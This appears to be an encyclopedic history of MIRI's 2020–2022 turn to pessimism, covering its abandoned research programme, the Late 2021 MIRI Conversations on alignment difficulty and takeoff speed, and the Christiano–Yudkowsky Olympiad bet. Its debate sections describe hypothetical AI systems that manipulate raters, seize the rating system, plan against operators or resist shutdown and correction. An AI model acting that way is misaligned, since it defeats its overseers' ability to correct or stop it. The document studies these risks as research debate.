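# MIRI's pessimism in 2022: the "Death with Dignity" post, the last MIRI conversations and the abandoned research programme

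## The research programme MIRI gave up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the danger from AI smarter than people. It is one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in its field. In December 2020 its leaders announced that their main research programme had largely failed. In late 2021 they debated with other researchers whether anyone else's approach was more promising, in long chat sessions that MIRI then published. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known writer, posted an essay on the premise that humanity would probably not survive and should try to die with dignity.

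MIRI's researchers feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. They had failed to achieve alignment, which means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In MIRI's view, much of the difficulty comes from how modern AI is made. Engineers set up a large network of adjustable numbers and train it by gradient descent: they run it on an example, measure the error and shift each number a little to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network works, often very well, but nobody wrote the finished program and nobody can simply read off what it aims at.

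MIRI (2024) recounted in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined the assumption more carefully, decided it was completely wrong, and turned the organisation towards alignment around 2003. For some years MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematics, and in June 2015 Nate Soares took over as executive director.

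MIRI called this mathematics Agent Foundations. The institute wanted a theory for reasoners that, like a real AI, are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than that world and have to reason about themselves. Textbook theory tends to treat a reasoner as separate from its world, like a chess player who sits outside the board. One result of MIRI's work was logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

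### The 2017 research directions

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside its first, and it later gave up this second one. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) presented it as an attack on the same problems from new angles, with software and experiments added to the theory. Both programmes aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or a very good mathematician in 1700, gets confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a modern student doesn't because they have learned the better concepts that later mathematicians developed.

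Soares thought people were confused in just this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at something. He used evolution as a warning, because it selected genomes only for reproduction but produced brains that want other things, such as ice cream and video games, and that invented birth control. Evolution produced intelligence without any understanding of it. AI researchers might likewise reach AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent and find that the system's internal targets differ from the ones they trained it on. He argued that improving the reliability of current systems would not help much, since an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

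The most ambitious strand of the programme sought to replace gradient descent with new low-level foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and alignable. The replacement had to be as broadly applicable as ordinary machine learning, but it could be slower and less convenient. Another strand looked for parts of thinking that could be transparent as thinking, without a return to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. The remaining strand consisted of experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computational environment. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years before. Much of the code was written in the programming language Haskell.

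Soares acknowledged that most outsiders would find the work of only academic interest, and that the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. But he was hopeful, writing that nobody involved expected the research to reach a dead end soon and that some thought it might lead to a way of approaching all the basic alignment problems.

Almost nobody outside MIRI could check, because it had also decided to keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. It mainly worried that a real understanding of alignable optimisation might help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic, which tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation, as an example of a discovery that would be harmless to publish, because it makes computing safer without making it faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which can't classify a picture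 by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. It also chose privacy because researchers who knew their ideas would become public avoided whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in private.

Soares also listed the drawbacks of secrecy, including harder recruiting, less outside feedback and donors who could not judge what they were funding, and he expected most of them to occur in full. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whom MIRI funds but does not employ, later criticised the secrecy as overconfidence in MIRI's "ability to steer the right way without the help of external critique". Kosoy objected more to MIRI hiding its management and plans than to it hiding technical results. This seems the right objection to judge the policy by, because few outsiders were in a position to notice when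 the programme went wrong.

### The December 2020 update

The first public sign of trouble came in December 2019, when MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published a much blunter statement by Soares. He wrote that the attempt to find workable foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there.

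He did not know why. It might have been MIRI's poor execution, the difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Another attempt by a better team would make sense if MIRI had executed poorly, but not if the theory was flawed. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might yet rescue the projects.

MIRI gave up the programme because it was moving too slowly. AGI would arrive at some unknown date, and alignment work finished after that date would be worthless. MIRI therefore reasoned that it was better to drop a project that was too slow and look for one that could affect the first AGI systems, even if the slow project would have succeeded eventually. This is a sensible rule, but it depends on guesses about how soon AGI is coming and how hard alignment is. It also assumes that there is something better to switch to, which MIRI did not have.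 Its leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals from other groups and described themselves as regrouping.

Some of the programme's staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI had forecast spending of $6.8 million for 2020. It later estimated that it had spent slightly more than $7.4 million, and attributed most of the excess to moving staff out of Berkeley and other pandemic precautions. The final figure was $7.7 million, its highest for any year from 2019 to 2024, and the team was then at its largest. Spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

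MIRI continued its theoretical work in Agent Foundations, although people sometimes take the announcement to mean that it had given up on theory altogether. Scott Garrabrant had just produced Cartesian frames, a framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth is not among one's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its probability over a set of hypotheses and runs into trouble if none of them is true. An AI smaller than the world can hardly have the exact truth among its hypotheses. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, was comparing eleven proposals for building safe AI using more or less existing methods.

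Kosoy thought MIRI had looked for its theory in the wrong place because it was very keen on logic and causal networks and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of when a system that learns from data will do well on new cases. Yudkowsky rejected this description, replying, "We looked under some street lights where the light was better." Other people, he said, were searching in the dark until a bad solution met their own vague standards. He explained that MIRI wanted to train researchers on problems where a wrong answer could be recognised by formal criteria that even a beginner would have to accept.

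Kosoy answered that a training exercise should end at some point, and that searching under the street light had helped to define the problems but would not find the solutions. If MIRI had chosen to search there out of despair, Kosoy thought the despair was premature. Game theory, information theory and the theory of computation all began as vague ideas with little data behind them, and each became solid mathematics in the last century. Kosoy also expected a fairly good theory of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, within about a decade. Yudkowsky's reply does not seem to meet this objection. It explains why MIRI began with logic, but hardly explains why MIRI stayed with it while systems that learn from data took over the field.

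### "Incredibly grim"

By September 2021 MIRI had not found a better plan. That month Yudkowsky held a long online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). One guest asked how he would reassign everyone's research if he were dictator. He said that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

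Yudkowsky's remaining hope was for what he called a miracle. MIRI glossed this as a "positive model violation", meaning that the world turns out to be more favourable than he believed. He thought no specific miracle was likely enough to prepare for. But a civilisation that was doing things properly would be better placed to use a miracle if one came, so people could try "to die with more dignity on the mainline", the course of events he thought most likely. This phrase anticipated the slogan of the April 2022 post.

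Yudkowsky mainly blamed technical difficulty. He expected that if a careful group built AGI first, others would have it between three months and two years later, through their own research or by stealing the code, and one of them would eventually run it at a dangerous strength. To prevent that, the careful group would need an AI powerful enough to stop everybody else, and he thought aligning such an AI in two years was too hard. Cooperation among a handful of laboratories would give them some more time, but he saw no use for it without progress on alignment. He was also unpleasantly surprised by how little design work was needed to build systems that generalise, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. Both were bad news for MIRI, which had just spent years on an alternative to those systems.

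Yudkowsky had some ideas, which he called stupid, for machine learning experiments, and wanted a closed team of trusted people to try them. He was scathing about the rest of the field. He thought the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, then one of the most prominent alignment researchers, were "all wrong", but still considered him one of the few people trying to have any. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get too little done too late. Most other work seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable.

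In the comments on the *Discussion*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi complained that MIRI had chosen research only indirectly relevant to alignment, got stuck, and then declared that everyone else was faking it instead of trying to align neural networks. Shimi wrote that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core thought aligning such systems was impossible, and that even Hubinger, inside MIRI, did not. Shimi later apologised for the tone and framing, but not for the underlying concerns. Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky had called success very unlikely, not impossible. One of them, Vaniver, compared the field to people building a bridge to the moon, where stronger metal lets them build higher but the person who understands the problem best is the least encouraged by that.

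Vaniver's analogy is a good one if the problem really is like a bridge to the moon, but that was the point in dispute. MIRI's failure was evidence about its own approach but not evidence that other approaches would fail, so pessimism about those needed separate arguments.

### From research to politics

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for new plans, kept both research programmes going on a smaller scale and wrote up its views. It made its next big decision in 2023 and explained at the start of 2024 that policy and communications would now probably rank above research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

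By then MIRI had even less hope of a timely technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public had also reacted better than expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. In the 2021 chat Yudkowsky had been wary of stirring up public fear, which he thought would bring a short delay at best and might well push governments into a race. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save anyone, but it thought everything else was even less likely to.

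Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the update itself, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage in the longer term and that solid technical evidence would do more to persuade regulators and laboratories than philosophical argument aimed at the public. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, believed humanity should not attempt to align such systems at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. One commenter outside MIRI thought the whole retreat was premature, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared this to the decades physicists spent looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea.

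MIRI's spending reflected its new priorities. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, and was hiring for communications and for a technical governance team, which studies how a halt to AI development could work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller, and the governance team drafted an international agreement to accompany the book's argument. MIRI then held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. For 2026 it budgeted around $8 million and planned to hire more people, write less itself and help others raise the alarm instead. About $2.3 million of that budget was labelled "research", but this was now largely governance work, and MIRI kept only a small amount of technical alignment work in-house.

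During the fundraiser a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and which of the failures had been justified. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, replied that the big research push had produced essentially nothing but was still "absolutely the right bet", because the idea was speculative but had a chance of being amazing. Sabien dated the push to 2020 and 2021, later than MIRI's own accounts do, and may have meant its final phase. To judge whether the bet was right, outsiders would need to know how good the idea looked at the time, but MIRI has left most of the work unpublished.

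## The debate with Ngo and Shah about whether alignment can work

In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky set out to argue that other people's approaches to alignment would fail too. From September to November he and Soares held chat-room debates with researchers from other groups, including Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. MIRI published the logs almost unedited as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. It released the last of them at the end of February 2022 and invited readers to question the main participants that same week.

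Ngo worked on AI governance, and Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised research for the rest of the field. Both took the danger from AI seriously but didn't see why Yudkowsky was so sure of disaster.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Shah summarised Yudkowsky's side of the Ngo debate for the newsletter and sent both debaters a draft to correct. The draft opens the last log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), and sets out the argument in four steps:

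1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either somebody destroys the world with it, or somebody uses it for a pivotal act, which is an action that prevents any later AI from destroying the world.
2. Either way, the AI has to produce plans that change the world a great deal. Such plans only work if their maker predicts consequences, looks for obstacles and finds ways around them. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, and does not mean the ethical theory of the same name.
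3. Developers select AI systems for doing impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that plan like this. But the selection does not determine what the plans aim at, and survival and power are useful for almost any aim. An AI that pursued them far enough would drive humanity extinct.
4. None of the methods that people have suggested seems to prevent this.

Yudkowsky objected to Shah calling this his "main argument", because he had tailored it to Ngo's questions. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the AI's goals. Yudkowsky wanted him to say instead that it would follow "by default", so as not to rule out other kinds of solution. He made similar corrections throughout the debates. When Ngo thought he was calling something impossible, Yudkowsky would answer that it was possible but very hard "to do correctly on your first try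 when a failed attempt kills you".

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. In the first log, he and Ngo treated this only as an indication of the power required. Yudkowsky said he had something easier to align in mind, though it was just as politically unacceptable. Ngo suggested milder acts, such as monitoring every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together, or showing world leaders evidence that would frighten them into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought that no government would agree to strict enough monitoring, and that only an AI with a superhuman talent for manipulation could produce persuasive enough evidence. Ngo complained that the whole framing assumed doom by default. The framing matters a great deal, because if weak AI and ordinary politics could end the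 danger, nobody would need to align the kind of AI that Yudkowsky was worried about.

Consequentialism, in Yudkowsky's sense, covers any process that finds actions leading to a particular result. A cat that catches mice in many different rooms has a little of it. He asked people to imagine a time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind, but it would still kill its builders if their deaths led to more paperclips. He therefore thought the danger came from the search for actions that achieve a result, whatever the psychology of the system doing the searching. He also thought AI skills would carry over to similar tasks, so you couldn't train a system to drive red cars very well and expect it to be hopeless with blue ones.

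Soares explained the connection to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or shut it down even though they built it imperfectly. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and later trades the two apples for four oranges, has wasted an orange. A plan that succeeds at something difficult has to avoid such waste, so that all its parts push the same way, like the light in a laser. To hit a distant target, the laser also has to refocus when there is fog and redirect itself when there are mirrors. A human who shuts the AI down is like fog, and a human who changes its goal is like a mirror, so the makers are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY" to this summary of his views, though he corrected most of the others.

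Ngo doubted that consequentialism was a clear enough idea to support predictions about real systems, and asked what it had predicted in advance. Without such evidence, he told Yudkowsky, hearing that something followed from consequentialism was much like hearing George Soros say that something followed from his theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was more like probability theory or calculus, and that nobody expects calculus to lead to the discovery of a planet. Ngo pointed out that it is very clear how calculus applies to planets. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to teach people to see consequentialism, and thought they might need homework exercises that he hadn't managed to devise, which left Ngo with little except advance predictions by which to judge the idea.

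### Ngo's ways out

Ngo mainly hoped that AI would help solve alignment before it became dangerous. He argued that evolution had shaped humans to survive and compete for power, whereas developers could train an AI just to answer questions or prove theorems. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning without pursuing goals to any great extent. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that if aliens promised to save the world in exchange for a proof of one hard theorem, he would immediately try to build a shallow theorem-prover. But he thought alignment research involved forming hypotheses about the real world, planning experiments, writing AI code and perhaps modelling human psychology in detail, which were some of the most dangerous things an AI could be good at. In his reply to Shah's summary, he used the phrase "nonwet water" for an AI that could do these things and still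 be weak enough to be safe.

Ngo also proposed an AI that states plans and leaves humans to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer, but argued that a planner that only considers hypothetical situations becomes as dangerous as an ordinary one once someone gives it the real situation. He added that if a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it hardly matters whether the DNA sequence goes straight to a laboratory or a human retypes it into an email. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will execute the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

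Another suggestion was to constrain the AI's reasoning. Ngo imagined an AI scientist that works well for a few days and then loses track of what it is doing, because nobody trained it to have a long memory. Yudkowsky counted limits like this among the obvious precautions but did not trust them. He recalled that a language model, Transformer-XL, could handle passages of about 4,000 tokens (the chunks of text that such models process) after training on passages of about 380.

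Ngo's last proposal was to give the AI a goal about its plans, such as obedience to the user, instead of a goal about the world. He thought enough training data could make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in humans. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise the number of one's genes in later generations. Evolution selected for that outcome, but people have no such instinct. Yudkowsky also thought rules about conduct were a clumsy way of getting results, because a simple goal can produce complicated behaviour in a complicated world, while a rulebook would need a vast number of rules to produce the same behaviour.

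What Ngo called "task-based RL" (reinforcement learning) combines the proposals. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good results. In Ngo's version, according to MIRI, they would reward it for doing well on bounded tasks, probably using human ratings. Yudkowsky in effect answered this when he told Shah that he knew of no pivotal task for which anyone could collect lots of correctly labelled examples, which suggests that he thought the tasks humans can rate safely are too small to save the world.

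Much of this depends on how far AI can get without thinking deeply. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo started from the observation that AI had solved several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected. In their last conversation, on 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the same would be true of science. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics shallowly, as it had played Go, by combining huge numbers of memorised patterns. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science. But he thought that inventing nanotechnology would require new concepts, and asked why an AI able to invent them wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans. He predicted that GPT-4, and later GPT-5, would largely not write correct science papers.

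AI systems have since proved major open theorems, so Yudkowsky underestimated how far the descendants of GPT-3 would get. It is harder to say who was right about depth. He had added that if a system did learn to do science, it had probably gone beyond "safe shallowness" in the process, so he could accept the proofs and still deny that the systems are shallow. Settling this would require a way to measure depth separately from success, which neither debater proposed.

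Soares thought two disagreements remained: whether "deep generality" is a useful concept that marks the point where AI becomes frightening, and how hard it would be to end the period of danger through politics or weaker AI. Ngo later said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard it is to coordinate rather than those about intelligence.

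### What "AI helps with alignment" means

Shah agreed with more of the argument than Ngo did. He accepted that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that people would build AI capable of it. But he thought that measures like Ngo's might keep AI safe up to the level needed for a pivotal act, and that the AI's reasoning might end up aimed at a good enough goal without much effort.

Yudkowsky suspected that optimists stayed optimistic only by being vague. According to him, "AI helps with alignment" can mean that AI reviews the literature, which is safe but won't save anybody. It can mean that a brilliant AI hands over a textbook from the future, which would be enough but requires an AI that could kill everyone. Or it can mean that researchers use AI to translate the inside of neural networks into human language. Shah meant the third. He suggested that an AI assistant could examine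 a network and give its parts names that humans understand, or rewrite the whole network as readable Python code. Another assistant could search for inputs that make the network misbehave, and developers could train on those.

Yudkowsky said he could think of endless ideas like this. If 5% of them worked, testing sixty would yield three successes. He expected them to provide better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, but no way to stop it. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs does change the system. Yudkowsky's point about vagueness is useful because these forms of help differ so much in power and danger. But it did not refute Shah, who had chosen one of them and still thought it would reduce the risk. As Shah noted, their underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is.

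### From safe training to dangerous use

Shah then asked for a concrete story of how things go wrong. Yudkowsky based his on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns how a game works and plans ahead. In the story, developers train a much larger version on video games, text, images, puzzles and robot tasks. It gets better at planning, and by predicting text it learns a lot about the humans who write it. Eventually it notices that people affect some of its tasks and starts making plans to manipulate those people. DeepMind notices this but can only suppress the behaviour without fixing its cause, while AGI keeps getting easier for everybody else to build.

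Shah found most of this plausible but wanted to know why the AI would have a bad goal. He suggested training it further on human judgements. The AI would see tweets, emails and other messages and write replies, which users would rate. At this stage it would be too weak to do serious harm or to fool the raters. Later its makers would use it for something dangerous, such as designing nanosystems, and hope that it still behaved as it had learned to.

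They could not simply extend the training to the dangerous tasks, because the first lethal design would kill the people rating it. Even if the raters survived, they might be unable to tell a good design from a bad one, and the AI might never produce a good one for them to reward. The AI would therefore have to carry its good behaviour into situations quite unlike its training. Yudkowsky accepted that such generalization is possible, since humans evolved on the savannah and went to the Moon, but he expected only part of what the AI had learned to carry over: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail."

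Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety here, but no strong reason to expect disaster. He thought that what people want might be natural enough for an AI to learn from the safe tasks alone. Soares answered that every task rewards the thinking patterns that make an AI effective, so training constantly reinforces them, while human values have no such simple form and aren't contained in the tasks. Shah replied that text from the internet contains plenty of human values, and that training on human ratings comes close to them too. His reply is good for an AI that learns from human writing, but weaker for one that mostly plays video games. It also explains only how an AI could know what people value, which both sides expected of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that it would care about those values.

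Shah was still dissatisfied at the end of the November chats. He felt the argument was circular, because whenever he asked why an AI's goal would be bad, the reply was about how a capable AI would behave if its goal were bad. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he added two reasons in February 2022.

One argument was Soares's 2018 comparison with evolution, which held that people's abilities carried over to new situations far better than their alignment with evolution's target, genetic fitness, did. This is evidence, but it comes from a single case. Ngo had already pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it, whereas an AI trained on internet text does have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky thought that strong selection would still produce things that merely go along with the target during training.

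His other reason was that human ratings contain systematic errors. If an AI learns exactly what produces the ratings and makes that its goal, it also learns that it can get high ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the rating system. So if the AI is powerful enough, the result would be fatal even if it learned the training target perfectly. This is a more direct reply to Shah than the argument from evolution, because it doesn't depend on the training going astray. But it assumes that the AI's goal ends up being high ratings, and not the things people were trying to rate.

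### Shutdown and CIRL

Yudkowsky also relied on MIRI's attempts to describe an AI that accepts shutdown. Standard theory represents an agent's preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. MIRI looked for a version of this theory in which the AI would let people press an off switch without trying to make them press it. Some of the resulting agents had a reason to talk people into shutting them down, and others would bet at absurd odds that nobody would press the switch. Soares said that MIRI had wanted to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, and that it had "failed".

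The failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, because people spent days at workshops on it and none of their ideas worked. But it doesn't prove that no solution exists. It also concerns ideal agents with explicit utility functions, and Shah did not believe that a real AGI must be coherent enough for corrigibility to fail in the same way.

Shah first offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample. A CIRL agent tries to satisfy a human's goal without knowing what it is, and treats the human's behaviour as evidence. It gives each possible goal U a probability and updates by Bayes' rule:

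P(U | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | U) × P(U)

While many goals remain plausible, the agent has good reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Once it is nearly certain of the goal, it learns little from a human shouting "stop" and carries on. That is fine if the goal is right, but which goal the agent settles on depends on P(behaviour | U), the assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the agent can become certain of the wrong goal and still stop listening.

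Yudkowsky said that CIRL had made "absolutely zero progress on the real problem". He said he had written down the same idea in 2001, and knew of no assumption that would reliably lead an AI to the right goal. Soares explained that corrigibility is meant to help you survive your mistakes, whereas CIRL only works if you haven't made the crucial mistake. Shah agreed that a CIRL agent would not let you shut it down, and realised that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean an AI that learns what people want. He kept the narrower claim that an AI can learn what is good while still being a coherent planner, and nobody disputed it.

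Shah had also misunderstood Yudkowsky to mean that any plan powerful enough to build nanosystems is dangerous, whoever makes it. Soares said that he himself would be capable of helping aliens improve their world, just not motivated to. He also agreed that a powerful planner that made only corrigible plans would mostly solve the problem. The hard part is aiming the planner, so Shah had been right to keep asking about the goal.

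### What experiments on weaker AI can tell us

Shah wondered whether Yudkowsky was so confident because he thought researchers could learn almost nothing about uncontrollable AI from experiments on AI they can control. Yudkowsky did not go quite that far. He said the researchers who failed to build AI at Dartmouth College in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. Yudkowsky saw no way to bet on it, because the failure he had in mind would kill everyone.

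Shah also suggested, admitting that this was uncharitable, that Yudkowsky and Soares might be assuming that everyone dies unless somebody has an ironclad argument for safety. Yudkowsky answered that rockets explode unless engineers prevent it at every point, because the strains are large compared with what the materials can bear. A designer who is wrong about a rocket doesn't usually find that the steel was stronger than expected. He wanted researchers to be pessimistic enough now that good surprises would be as likely as bad ones. But engineers learned how rockets fail by watching them fail, and nobody had seen a superintelligence fail, so the comparison is a good reason for caution but a weak reason to be nearly certain of disaster.

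Yudkowsky saw some use in experiments on weaker AI. He hoped, without much confidence, that the research group Redwood Research could train a system to recognise non-violence in GPT-3's outputs, then test it on text different enough to reveal what it had learned instead. Shah also expected some mismatch, and had about five contrived examples of it. But he said that GPT-3 did not understand the relevant concepts, whereas an AGI would already have them from its earlier training and might connect them in the right way. Such an experiment can therefore show that a learned rule differs from the intended one, but not that a more capable model would make the same mistake. Success in a weak model also cannot show that good behaviour would survive once a model could defeat its overseers, which is the change Yudkowsky was talking about.

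## The debate with Christiano about forecasting, and the Olympiad bet

How much people can learn from weaker AI depends partly on how long they can study systems that are almost dangerous. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, which people call soft if it is gradual and hard if it is sudden. In a soft takeoff, AI slightly too weak to overpower anyone would be around for years. Some of it would misbehave, researchers could test remedies on it, and governments would see what was coming. A hard takeoff might leave only days or months for this, so a safety method would have to work the first time on a kind of system nobody had handled before.

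Even a soft takeoff could be very fast compared with present growth, at which the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Paul Christiano, who thought a soft takeoff more likely, called a takeoff fast if the economy doubled in one year without first having doubled over four years. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind he thought Yudkowsky had in mind at 10–20%.

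### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky held the last of their published debates. Yudkowsky opened with a new result that he thought might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as it applied to current AI. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know how many it would have needed to match EfficientZero.

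The gain was much smaller than those figures suggest. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Christiano found this believable. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as good as the best method of the year before, which had been about four times as good as its predecessor. Successive gains of 4x, 2x and 4x were unremarkable for a test that few people were working on.

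The record for learning from so few frames had belonged to SPR, a method from a small academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR learned more from each frame because it predicted its whole internal summary of what would come next, while MuZero predicted little more than rewards. But MuZero searched ahead through possible moves. EfficientZero essentially combined the two methods, and Christiano thought any academic in the area would have expected that to work well. DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately.

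Holden Karnofsky, who was following the chat, asked why the argument had continued after the estimate of 4x. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, because he had first imagined a gain of ten to a hundred times. He agreed that 4x over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view. Three weeks later he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", but added that even jerky progress looks smooth most of the time, so Christiano should expect to win a little in most weeks and lose a larger amount every year or two.

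That is a fair point about how to score the forecasts, but someone has to record the results. Otherwise people will overlook the weeks when nothing surprising happens and treat each exciting paper as a refutation.

### The mainstream assumption

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, and not from an odd area that nobody had spent much on. Christiano said that "something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to world-changing AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. If something is worth a lot of money, he reasoned, many people will try to build it, and when many people work on something it usually improves in small steps. A clever idea from an uncrowded area leading to a big application would seriously challenge his view, for example if the Atari paper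 turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

One commenter objected that this depends on what counts as an area. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships. After a sudden breakthrough in AI, a defender of Christiano could always say that the crucial technique had been an uncrowded area of its own.

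Christiano answered that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. If the stakes are high, people notice a new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as they did with solar power and digital computers, so an observer can watch it catch up. This seems a good answer, because one can check whether the winning technique had serious money behind it before it won, instead of arguing about definitions. The commenter still thought that a wholly new technique might appear within a decade, in which case the warning would come only after it appeared.

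### Cheetahs and humans

Yudkowsky's best example of a sudden jump was the human species. He described human evolution as a race to general intelligence that one company won without any competitors. In his account, brains produce a mysterious substance, G, which isn't worth much in small amounts. Humans were slower than cheetahs until very recently, when they had enough G to build fast machines. An investor who cared only about running would therefore have put money into better cheetah muscles and ignored humans until near the end of the race. AGI might likewise attract little investment until it was about to take over, because it would be worse than specialised machines until then.

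Christiano conceded that human evolution looked more like Yudkowsky's picture than his own in how much the winner took. But he thought the analogy left out what he cared about, which was when AI would start to replace the people who *design* robots. In the analogy, cheetahs correspond to profitable robots, and humans outrunning cheetahs corresponds to an AGI working as a better robot. Nothing corresponds to AI designing robots, since natural selection couldn't hire early humans to breed faster cheetahs. Christiano expected AGI to be mediocre before it was great, and thought the mediocre version would be enormously valuable for speeding up research, especially research on AI. That would bring in huge investment years before the end.

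They also disagreed about whether a smaller amount of general intelligence is so useless. Christiano thought human brains were far better than other animals' brains at moving a body. He said that, given time to adapt, a human brain in an elephant's body would beat real elephants without tools. Yudkowsky called this "a strange viewpoint" and wondered whether the whole disagreement rested on it. Christiano thought the question mattered to whether AGI is like other machine learning. He was willing to hear from zoologists, though he worried that they would be biased in favour of animals.

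Yudkowsky used the metaphor of somebody adding a gear to a machine, rather than turning up a dial by 50% and making everything happen 50% faster. Once the gear was added, the machine would begin to move, perhaps slowly at first with humans pushing it along, and then gather speed. Human evolution is evidence that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because investors look for ways to make money from early AI systems and nobody did that with early hominids.

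### The bet

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions and offered to bet on any event he chose, preferably in AI. They found one disagreement, which Christiano (2022) recorded that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold under contest conditions at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

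They played for "bits" of credit and not for money. Whichever man had given the actual outcome the higher probability would gain the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log2(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bit.

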